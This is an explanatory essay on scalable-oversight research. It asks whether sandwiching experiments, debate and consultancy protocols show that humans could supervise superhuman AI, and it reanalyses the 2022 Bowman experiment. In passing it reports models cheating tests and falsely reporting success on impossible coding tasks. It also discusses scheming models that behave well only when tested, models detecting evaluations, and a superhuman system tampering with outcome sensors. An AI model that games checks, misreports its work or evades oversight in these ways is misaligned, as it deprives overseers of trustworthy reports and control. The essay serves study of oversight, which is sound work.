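# Whether successful sandwiching experiments are evidence that humans could oversee superhuman AI

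## What a sandwiching experiment is

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems reliably even when they know or can do more than their supervisors. A sandwiching experiment tests a method for doing this on a small scale. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so its ability is sandwiched between theirs. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model, and researchers then check that work against expert judgment or an answer key.

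Developers need such methods because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that this works well as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It stops working, in the paper's example, when a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, because no rater could tell whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) observes that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

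To test a method for supervising a model that exceeds human expertise, you would compare the verdicts people reach using the method with the right answers, but by assumption nobody has those answers. If somebody does have them, the model does not exceed human expertise, and the test covers an easier problem than the one that matters. A few superhuman systems can still be checked. Go programs play better than any person, but a novice can tell who won by counting the score at the end, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) discuss in *AI safety via debate*. Most of what people want from AI can't be checked so easily.

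In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed studying a model that exceeds some people instead of waiting for one that exceeds everybody. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3's training data included far more medical research than any one clinician reads, but also a great deal of dated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts, and nothing in its training made it favour the good material. In the proposed experiment, people with no medical training try to get only sound advice out of the model, without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. When they think they have succeeded, doctors grade the result. The lay group cannot check the model's advice, just as nobody could check a superhuman system's, but here doctors know the right answers. Cotra suggested similar projects in which people who cannot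 program try to match the judgments of software engineers, or people who barely know French try to match those of fluent translators.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the idea behind sandwiching to 2019 work by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, which OpenAI announced in *AI safety needs social scientists*. Irving and Askell proposed studying arguments between two AI systems by having two people argue in their place before a human judge. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first sandwiching experiment under that name in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and later work mostly follows their account of the design.

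### Roles and loops

In that account, the non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge needed both to perform it reliably and to check the model's performance. The experts have everything they need to check it and make an honest effort to do so. Their supervision is the best anyone could hope to achieve on the task.

The model in a sandwiching experiment must be able to do the task but fail to do it by default. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs poorly when someone simply asks. Both conditions are necessary because supervision can't draw out knowledge the model lacks, and it has nothing to add if the model already gives its best answer to anyone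 who asks.

One rule holds the design together. The non-experts may take no help from the experts until the final check, and that includes anything the experts have already written down. A lay group that could look up the clinical guidelines would only be showing that guidelines are useful. With a superhuman system there would be no guidelines to look up. (The rule cannot reach inside the model, which learned from expert writing in the first place. Burns and colleagues worry that this makes knowledge artificially easy to draw out of present models.)

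The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model by prompting it, questioning it and perhaps training it further, then checking the results and trying again. For the medical case, Bowman and colleagues imagine a first attempt in which people ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that the model repeatedly backs with consistent, reasonable-sounding support. They do not promise that this would work, and it might not, since a popular medical myth could pass the same test. The inner loop stops when the non-experts are convinced that the model now performs well, though nobody tells them whether they are right.

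The outer loop begins with experts reviewing the model's behaviour and comparing it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. The researchers learn from this where the method went wrong, revise it and send non-experts through the inner loop again. After enough rounds, they should be able to say whether any method of the kind is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. The researchers want a method that lets non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt, because with superhuman AI there would be no outer loop to correct them.

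That last requirement is easy to violate by accident. Each time researchers revise a method after seeing the experts' scores, they build a little expert knowledge into it. A method tuned over twenty rounds of medical questions may succeed because it has been fitted to those questions. Burns and colleagues, who ran a related experiment without human participants, checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, so they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks out of that process.

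### What researchers substitute

Hardly anyone runs the full design, because experts are expensive, suitable non-experts are hard to find, and the loops take time. Most experiments replace one or more of its parts.

The most common replacement for the experts is an answer key. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, which makes scoring instant and free. Without experts, however, they could not easily measure the best performance the same model could have reached under expert supervision. Using an answer key also excludes tasks that don't have one, such as health advice and essay feedback, where people disagree about what a good response is. The same experiment left out the training step, so participants could only talk to a fixed chatbot. Bowman and colleagues argued that success under this restriction is nearly as good as success in the full design, because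 the answers participants obtain could later be used to train the model.

Experimenters can also make people ignorant by withholding information. One of the two tasks in that experiment came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A college-educated adult can answer them after 15 to 30 minutes of reading. Participants got five minutes, so they had to rely on the model for most of the story. Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. Their judges saw only the arguments and short verbatim quotations, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judges did start out ignorant, and in 91% of the debates their opening estimate for either answer was between 45% and 55%. But not having seen a text is different from being unable to understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging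 strong LLMs*, call the hidden-text gap artificial. They argue that experiments should ideally also use gaps in reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge, because superhuman AI would probably be ahead of people in those as well. They ran some tasks with a hidden article and others where the judge saw everything but was the weaker reasoner.

In the third replacement, Kenton and colleagues used small or older language models instead of people to judge the arguments of a stronger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They made about five million model calls over nine tasks, a scale no study with human judges could approach. They acknowledge that a key uncertainty is whether humans could follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman AI, and a small model's performance does not settle it. Michael and colleagues instead kept human judges and had people, most of them from New York University's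 debate team, stand in for the powerful AI.

By 2026, an experiment could be called sandwiching even if its main run involved almost no people. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that asks a would-be website owner a long series of simple questions and turns the replies into a professional specification. In 37 cases, one language model played the owner and another graded the specifications. The researchers also checked the simulated owner against real users. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the specifications, they met 55% of the requirements with the tool, compared with 36% with free-form chat. However, the simulated owner had the true requirements from the start and only had to recognise them when asked. The experiment therefore tested whether people can convey what they want, rather than whether they can catch a model in an error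 they do not understand, which was the subject of Cotra's medical example.

### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

The non-experts work with the model according to an oversight protocol, a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge uses AI help to evaluate a stronger model's work. The judge may be a person or a smaller model. The simplest protocol is plain conversation, and three others recur in the literature.

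In consultancy, experimenters assign a single AI an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The AI argues for that answer, and the judge questions the AI before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which the model argues persuasively for falsehoods.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Since a capable model usually chooses correctly, a judge who trusts it will often be right.

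In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that each side therefore does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday destination. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever would weaken the other's case.

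The two forms of consultancy look alike but set very different standards. In assigned consultancy, the model argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Models in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues chose correctly on 84% of the questions without a hidden article or images, so a judge who always believed them would get the same score on those questions. A protocol that brings judges to 80% is therefore much better than believing everything in the assigned form, but slightly worse than doing so in the open form. Ordinary chatbot use is closer to the open form, as was the conversation task that Bowman's participants faced. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also uses the term consultancy for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, though outside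 the laboratory nobody sets the chance that the answer is right at one half.

### The gap recovered

Raw accuracy says little unless one knows how far there was to go. A common way to express the result is the share of the distance between unaided non-experts and experts that the protocol covers:

gap recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

In an invented example, non-experts answer 40% of a set of legal questions correctly on their own and 70% with a protocol, while lawyers answer 90%. The protocol closes (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.6, of the gap between the non-experts and the lawyers. A value of 0 would mean that the protocol made no difference, 1 that the non-experts matched the lawyers, and a negative value that the protocol lowered their accuracy.

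The figure depends on the ceiling chosen. If an answer key replaces the lawyers, the ceiling becomes 100% and the same performance recovers only 0.5 of the gap. The formula also omits the model's own score, which a reader has to find separately. If the model alone gets 65%, participants who copied every one of its answers would recover 0.5 of the gap to the lawyers, so most of the 0.6 would require no supervision.

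Burns and colleagues published this measure as "performance gap recovered", applying it to trained models instead of assisted people. The floor is a small model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels. They then measure how much of the gap the same strong model closes when it is trained on the small model's flawed labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of the much older GPT-2.

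### The dispute

A positive result is a finding that non-experts using a protocol did clearly better than a stated baseline, such as the model alone. Bowman and colleagues reported one in 2022 and several more have followed, although Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tried. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)

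Correction: the last sentence above repeats its title by mistake. This paragraph replaces the whole of "The dispute":

A result is positive when non-experts using a protocol do clearly better than a stated baseline, such as the model alone. Bowman and colleagues reported one in 2022 and several more have followed, although Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tried. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production. People disagree about what the positive results show about superhuman oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks where no expert could check the answer unaided. Critics consider them weak evidence, arguing that averages hide rare failures, the tasks favour the methods, the models are not trying to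 mislead anyone, and researchers learn more from failures than from successes. Defenders reply that the experiments help researchers build tools and find failures early, and that they test mechanisms that should carry over to stronger systems, as Cotra expected the methods to do.

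## The case that success carries over, and the dispute about the analogy

Cotra's 2021 proposal ended with an appendix on what to do once a model is better than every person at a task, so that nobody can serve as the expert. Cotra was unsure how anyone would check a method at that point, but thought that methods which had worked in sandwiching experiments stood a good chance of continuing to work. If researchers had kept all expert knowledge out of a method, and it had worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, Cotra saw no particular reason why it should stop working as models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

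On this view, there is no particular reason for an oversight method to stop working once a model knows more than the best human. A lay person could supervise a model that knows as much medicine as a family doctor, a family doctor could supervise one that knows as much as a specialist, and a specialist could supervise one that knows more than any specialist. In each case the supervisor knows less than the model, and the rules of debate, for example, don't depend on where human knowledge ends. Anyone who expects debate to work in the first two cases but fail in the third should be able to say what is different about the third.

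Julian Michael, who led the debate experiment with hidden stories, draws the same inference in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Michael says that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert performance, that is evidence that experts using it could get correct superhuman work out of a model. Michael acknowledges that the team's success came from a single domain, reading comprehension, and that tests at Google DeepMind on exam questions had not favoured debate. Michael also acknowledges that the experiments had shown only that judges become more accurate, whereas the aim is to train models that are reliably truthful.

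Bowman and colleagues set a higher standard. They want non-experts to succeed on the first attempt across a wide range of tasks, and to keep doing so as models become more capable. They would take this as a sign that the method is likely to be able to align broadly superhuman systems, "at least in some important ways". The condition about increasingly capable models matters because a method that keeps working as models improve gives researchers a trend to extrapolate, which is better than a single score.

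The inference in its strongest form has five premises, and critics have a quarrel with each of them.

1. People using the method get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do. Critics who argue that averages hide rare failures dispute this, since a method can clearly beat its baseline and still be unreliable.
2. The method itself earns the success. No expert knowledge leaked into it, and people did not just accept whatever the model told them. Critics who suspect that participants mostly trusted the model dispute this.
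3. The same method works on many kinds of task and for people at different skill levels. Critics who say that researchers chose favourable tasks dispute this, as do those who doubt that so general a method is within reach.
4. Nothing the method relies on changes when experts take the non-experts' place and the model moves ahead of the experts. Critics of the analogy dispute this.
5. The model behaves the same way whether or not anyone holds the right answers. This is false of a scheming model, one that behaves well when tested because it is pursuing aims of its own that testing might frustrate.

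If all five premises hold, experts using the method should get reliable work out of a model somewhat better than they are. Critics who say that failures are more informative than successes question how much a successful experiment supports the premises, but they need not deny any of them.

Cotra's argument depends mostly on the premise about many tasks and skill levels, which so far has little evidence behind it. Recchia and colleagues point out that although human-AI teams beat both humans and models working alone in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, other researchers have found the benefits of such teams to be highly task-dependent. Cotra also wanted methods that would not need much more human work if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions no progress on this, and its authors knew of no work on how people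 could keep up with the quantity of code and experiments that automated AI researchers would produce.

### From one step to a chain of steps

Cotra's conclusion applies to AI slightly more capable than the best humans. People who want to extend it to much more capable systems propose proceeding in small steps, with each generation of AI helping to supervise the next.

In a 2025 online exchange with an Anthropic researcher, a commenter argued that an aligned model N can help people align model N+1. The commenter added that since N+1 is less capable than N for most of its training, people can give it good values early and keep them in place. The commenter compared the plan to mathematical induction, in which you prove a statement for a first case and then prove that each case implies the next. The first case was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which the commenter considered aligned. The commenter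 said that "the sandwiching paper" had tested the induction step and that "it worked wonderfully".

This is much too strong. The commenter may have meant the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who call their method a trivial baseline and write that it did not fully succeed. Their participants talked to one fixed chatbot. Nobody trained a model, so the experiment produced no next generation, and no AI supervised another. A proof by induction also requires the step to hold for every N, and an experiment can test it for only one or two values of N.

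The Anthropic researcher agreed that the plan is the main hope and gave it a reasonable chance, with two reservations. Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, so it was not yet running the chain the commenter described. Also, if capabilities grow exponentially, each model is further ahead of its predecessor than the last one was, so each step in the chain is harder than the one before. Another participant objected that this depends on the unit of measurement. An exponential curve becomes a straight line if you take its logarithm, and ratings based on how often one model beats another had been rising roughly linearly, so on that scale the gap between generations stays roughly constant.

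The argument depends on how hard it is for one generation to detect the next one's mistakes, which neither scale measures. Even a small, constant risk of failure at each handover adds up. For example, if each of ten handovers independently had a 95% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 60% of the time.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out the chain more carefully. It describes a series of AI research agents in which Agent N works with human researchers to align Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan needs a first agent that is not scheming, and the hope is that if each gap in capability is small, the current agent will be able to do the research needed to cross it.

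They argue that this could fail even if no agent sabotages anything. Agents trained on human approval make their remaining mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and some of those mistakes will be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test. Current models already make many errors that people can catch, and the problem seems to get worse on harder tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reports success in 29% of samples.

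In a sandwiching experiment, the experts would find such errors at the end, but a chain of agents has no experts to check it, and a step that fails in this way looks exactly like one that succeeds. Bowkis and colleagues add that in most fields later research can correct undetected errors, but here the correction might come only after developers have deployed a misaligned system.

### Whether experts stand where non-experts stood

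In *Protocol evaluations*, Fabien Roger (2024) questions the analogy. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts apply a method and experts judge the outcome. When AI exceeds human expertise, experts will apply the method, and success will depend on whether the outcome is actually good. Roger thinks the relation between non-experts and experts may be a poor match for the relation between experts and actual goodness, and regards this as a big flaw in the approach.

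It is hard to decide how ignorant the non-experts should be. Researchers can give people five minutes with a story or none at all, but nobody knows which of these, if either, puts them as far behind the model as the best scientists would be behind a superhuman one. Roger warns that if the gaps don't match, a model may behave differently in the experiment than under real oversight, even if it is not scheming. In 2024 Roger did not think this mattered much yet, because a bigger difference from the dangerous case was that the AI systems in the experiments were too weak to be dangerous. This reason will stop applying as models improve.

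The two gaps may also differ in kind. When a lay person misjudges medical advice, somebody has usually written down the correction and the model has probably read it, but nobody has written down corrections to the best experts' mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues describe a class of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which even specialists' judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. In a sandwiching experiment run in 1880, a model would have scored worse for doubting that the aether existed.

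For some questions there may be no suitable expert. One commenter on Cotra's proposal imagined lay workers who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support it, and asked what it would mean for a method to lead the lay workers to the experts' answer. Michael raises the related problem that what people say they want often differs from what an ideal version of them would want after careful reflection, and no such version exists to give feedback in training. A truthful model would therefore not solve everything, even though people could ask it what they should do.

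None of this shows that the continuity argument is wrong, but it does answer the challenge to sceptics to name something that could change between sandwiching experiments and the oversight of superhuman AI.

Roger proposes to fix the analogy by choosing a different kind of task. Suppose a company wants to know whether its method can make a powerful model do good research on AI alignment, a field in which even the best people know little. The company would first remove string theory, a branch of theoretical physics, from the model's training data. It would then use the same method to try to make the model do good string theory research, with supervisors who know about as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment. Finally, it would use the withheld physics to check whether the model had helped.

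In this design, the supervisors are as skilled in their subject as the people who would do the real job are in theirs, and their conclusions can be checked against decades of further progress by physicists. The company can also test its most powerful model instead of a weaker stand-in. Roger argues that a method that worked in many such fields should also work for alignment research, with two exceptions. No test can run for as long as real use, so it may miss rare failures, and a powerful model may detect that it is being tested, which matters if it is scheming.

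Withholding a whole field would be hard in practice. String theory appears in papers on geometry, black holes and particle physics, so removing only the obvious texts would leave much of it behind, while removing everything related would produce a noticeably different model. The proposal matches the supervisors' level of ignorance well, but physicists can check many results in string theory by calculation, so a method could pass and still fail on alignment questions where nobody agrees what a good answer looks like.

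Cotra had suggested two other ways to test whether a method works beyond the level of the best humans, using stock-picking as the example. In the first, researchers give the same AI assistance to top hedge fund analysts and to ordinary people, and each group trains a model. If the method works, the two models should behave alike, because individual expertise should hardly matter. But they might also behave alike because both groups picked up the same mistakes from the same assistants, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the method works. The second test avoids this problem by waiting a year, until researchers know which stocks rose, and comparing the model with one trained on that record, which is a better standard than any analyst. Cotra would use outcomes only to check methods during research, because a strongly superhuman system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that people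 use to measure outcomes.

### The client and the lawyer

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone would find a general method in the first place. Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising part of Cotra's proposal, but saw an 80% chance that nobody could solve the problem across domains without major conceptual progress. Cotra agreed that experts must stay out of the process entirely, and regretted not stressing this more. Cotra also allowed that conceptual progress might be necessary, but thought attempts at sandwiching could help produce it. Because few people had tried, Cotra thought it was too early to say whether the problem was pretty easy or very hard.

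Wentworth replied that people had been trying to solve the sandwich problem for centuries. In one example, a business owner who knows little law (the non-expert) needs a contract from a lawyer (the model) who doesn't know what the owner wants. The expert is a business owner who also knows contract law. Solving the problem would mean that the ordinary owner and the lawyer could together produce a contract as good as the expert owner's. Wentworth expected the expert owner's contract to usually be much better, and reported seeing the same pattern with product designers who could or couldn't program and with people taking out mortgages.

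In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That much study is impractical in ordinary life, but AI might make a similar result practical by simulating a large team of people who each think briefly. Cotra gave the example of a house buyer choosing among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, which in turn have dozens of features worth checking. Simulated copies of the buyer could each check one feature of one neighbourhood and pass their verdicts to other copies, who would compare neighbourhoods until one was left. Wentworth observed that this assumes problems break into manageable pieces, and Cotra agreed. House-hunting breaks up quite well, but a contract is harder to divide because two clauses can each look harmless and still do damage together.

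The legal example is good evidence that a client who hires an expert remains ignorant, but it is weaker evidence about scalable oversight. Few clients can afford a second lawyer to attack the first one's draft, so centuries of legal practice have not tested what cheap, tireless critics could do. Wentworth's standard is also demanding. Clients regularly get contracts that serve them well enough, even if clients with legal expertise would have got better ones. Oversight might likewise be safe without recovering the whole gap.

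People who defend delegation to AI add that most white-collar work is done for somebody else, and that checking work is often easier than doing it. Sceptics answer that the person delegating could often have done the work, or mainly needs it to look right. In a later essay, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth predicts that the client's ignorance will be the main bottleneck. The expert may hide problems, or both sides may wrongly believe they understand each other. A well-meaning expert may also give up on a confused client and guess. Zhou and colleagues' question-asking tool is meant for such clients, who cannot fully specify what they want.

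Alignment research looks hard to check. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) summarises the worry as garbage in, garbage out, since people who do not know how to do the research may be little better at grading it. Its example is the 2021 dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and many informed readers could not tell who was right.

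### When a success is weak evidence

How far a positive result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to happen anyway. The likelihood ratio expresses this. Call a method sound if it would let experts oversee superhuman AI and doomed if it would not. For a successful experiment,

likelihood ratio = P(success if the method is sound) / P(success if the method is doomed)

Suppose that a sound method would pass a sandwiching experiment 90% of the time and a doomed one 80% of the time. A success then multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 90/80, or 1.125, so somebody who gave the method a 20% chance of being sound should now give it about 22%. A success is weak evidence when a doomed method would have been almost as likely to produce it, however large the gain in accuracy.

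Some sceptics place sandwiching results in this category. One wrote in an online discussion that they had always expected AI systems below human level to be able to oversee each other, so seeing it happen told them little about superhuman ones. Proponents can reply that some doomed methods would fail as soon as non-experts tried them, and an experiment that weeds those out has a ratio above 1. An experiment that more closely resembles overseeing superhuman AI should weed out more doomed methods, which is the main attraction of the string theory test.

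If a general solution is as hard as Wentworth thinks, one that worked in many fields without any expert involvement would be surprising and therefore strong evidence. But Wentworth also expected the most impressive-looking results to come from projects that had avoided the hard part. Judging how strong the evidence is therefore requires knowing how the participants got their answers as well as how many they got right.

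Repeated successes add less evidence than they seem to. Likelihood ratios from separate experiments can be multiplied only if the results are independent both when the method is sound and when it is doomed to fail on superhuman AI. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety researchers may misjudge how far their evidence rests on shared assumptions and methods, and this applies to sandwiching too. Ten successes on multiple-choice questions with answer keys may all have the same explanation, and a doomed method that passed the first test would probably pass the other nine.

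## The first positive result and its reanalysis

In the experiment that Bowman and colleagues published in November 2022, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions more accurately than they or the assistant could alone. This is evidence about overseeing superhuman AI only if the gain came from people telling the assistant's good answers from its bad ones. But they could also have improved by answering the questions they already knew and copying the assistant's answers to the rest.

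### The 2022 experiment

The assistant was an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Participants used it to answer two sets of four-choice questions. One set, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, with its long stories and five-minute limit. Participants could also search these stories themselves.

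Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then 100 different ones without it. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which breaks the rules of sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues allowed this because they wanted participants to see which of their tactics worked, and thought the questions were too varied for one answer to help with the next.

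Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants from each task, so the results come from four people per task. Working alone, one excluded participant scored 84% on MMLU, where the other four averaged 57%, and another scored 89% on QuALITY, where the others averaged 49%. Both did better than the assistant, so they could hardly serve as non-experts.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
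|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

With the best prompting method, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times and based its answer on the attempt that a scoring model rated highest. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. The MMLU figure is only a guess by the test's creators at what a committee of specialists would score.

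The share of the gap between unaided people and experts that the assisted participants recovered was

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 0.55

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 0.63

With the best prompting and no supervision, the assistant would have recovered 0.26 and 0.41 of the same gaps. Relative to the assistant's best score, the participants closed about 40% of the remaining gap to the experts on MMLU and 37% on QuALITY. That is a large improvement for a method as simple as letting people chat with the assistant.

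The method is less impressive as a way of getting reliable answers. When the four participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. The vote reached that level on 84 out of 100 questions on MMLU and 89 on QuALITY. The group therefore gave about 16 of its 22 wrong answers on MMLU, and 11 of its 14 on QuALITY, with 99% confidence. Checking only the less confident answers would have missed most of the mistakes. The voting rule partly explains this overconfidence, because it multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they were independent, even though all four had consulted the same assistant.

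Participants reported several tactics that seemed to help. On MMLU, they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. They also turned each choice into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions so that the assistant would not stick to an earlier mistake. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then looked for them in the story.

These tactics could fail. One question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. In fresh conversations, a participant asked the assistant whether the answer was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The assistant rejected both, so the participant chose democratic. The assistant had called laissez-faire leadership the least productive in one reply and authoritarian leadership the least effective in the other. These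 replies contradicted each other, but noticing that would not have given the participant the right answer.

Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified using plain conversation to oversee more capable systems, and they gave six reasons.

1. They had simplified the design by using an answer key and leaving out the training step.
2. Because participants saw the correct answers, they never had to judge for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use.
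3. Asking a model questions may leave much of its knowledge untouched. Other incentives, or tools for inspecting its internal workings, might bring out more.
4. Leaving out the two high scorers was hard to avoid, but it made cases where the assistant was no help harder to observe.
5. Participants were sometimes highly confident of wrong answers, which rules the method out where the stakes are high.
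6. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the assistant had already had some training for this task. Oversight will matter most on tasks that are unlike a model's training.

The second reason is the most damaging to any extrapolation, because people overseeing a superhuman system will have no answer key.

### Knowing some answers and copying the rest

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts of these conversations, along with those of a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model. On MMLU, longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers, the opposite of what you might expect if cross-examining the assistant was what helped. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. They did best when they sent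 no messages. The difference was larger in the replication, where they sent an average of 3.6 messages when they were right and 5.8 when they were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the others. This strategy requires at most a short conversation.

The transcripts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. Participants also did more than ask once and copy the reply, since even their correct answers took four or five messages on average. Still, the transcripts undermine the idea that the gain on MMLU must have come from skilful questioning.

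A little arithmetic shows how much deference could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. They will get a quarter of their guesses right, for a total of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, and no more or less often on the questions the person knows. If k is the share of questions the person knows and m is the model's accuracy, a person who defers on everything else will score

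accuracy of the pair = k + (1 − k) × m

Here that is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60, or 76%. The pair scores 21 points higher than the person alone and 16 points higher than the model alone, which would count as a clear positive result. Yet the person has not detected any errors by examining the model's output. They didn't need the model on the questions they knew, and on the others they accepted all of its wrong answers, which amount to 24 in every 100 questions on the test.

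If the same person uses a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95, or 97%, so the person adds 2 points. That gain depends on the model still making mistakes on questions the person can answer. If all its mistakes are on other questions, the pair scores 95% and the person adds nothing. In superhuman oversight, no person knows the answers to the questions that matter, so k is zero and the pair's score equals the model's own accuracy.

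The formula comes close to the real MMLU result. An unaided score of 57.2% on four-choice questions corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers and guessing the rest. The assistant was also right 57.2% of the time when asked directly. Deferring to it on the questions they didn't know would give participants 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, and they scored 75.4%. This doesn't show that they deferred, because people don't know exactly which of their answers are right, and questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. Both would lower the score that deference could reach. But you can't tell from the score alone whether anyone caught the assistant in a mistake.

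On QuALITY, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and its outcome. Participants sent 4.5 messages on average whether they ended up right or wrong, and there was no significant difference in the replication either. Nobody could know the plot of an unfamiliar story in advance, so the strategy of answering what you know would have helped little. Participants could, however, ask for a quotation and check that it was really in the text. This looks much more like oversight, though it depends on having a trustworthy source to search.

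### Taking away what people know

Recchia and colleagues tested whether questioning a model helps when people have little knowledge of their own. They recruited 192 people online, and everyone answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and their instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly.

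Participants scored 55% alone, barely better than guessing. With the model they scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by copying its original answers. Half of the participants first read an argument by the model for each of the two choices, a kind of one-turn debate. This half scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone or from the other half.

The participants did catch some mistakes, finishing with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model gave the correct answer this time. In another 12, the person made a lucky mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. So people with almost no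 relevant knowledge corrected about one in five of the model's wrong answers by questioning it.

The participants lost more than they gained because they also rejected right answers. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they got about 100 questions wrong on which the model had been right. On a two-choice question, rejecting a wrong answer gains a point and rejecting a right one loses a point. A model that is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one, so to improve on it a judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. These participants rejected about 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, a ratio of about two. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 19. Judges who are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones can therefore raise accuracy with a weak model and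 lower it with a strong one.

In an unplanned analysis of the questions the model had originally answered incorrectly, participants who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't. This result is more encouraging because an overseer needs to be accurate when the model is wrong, but the improvement was too small to show up in the overall score.

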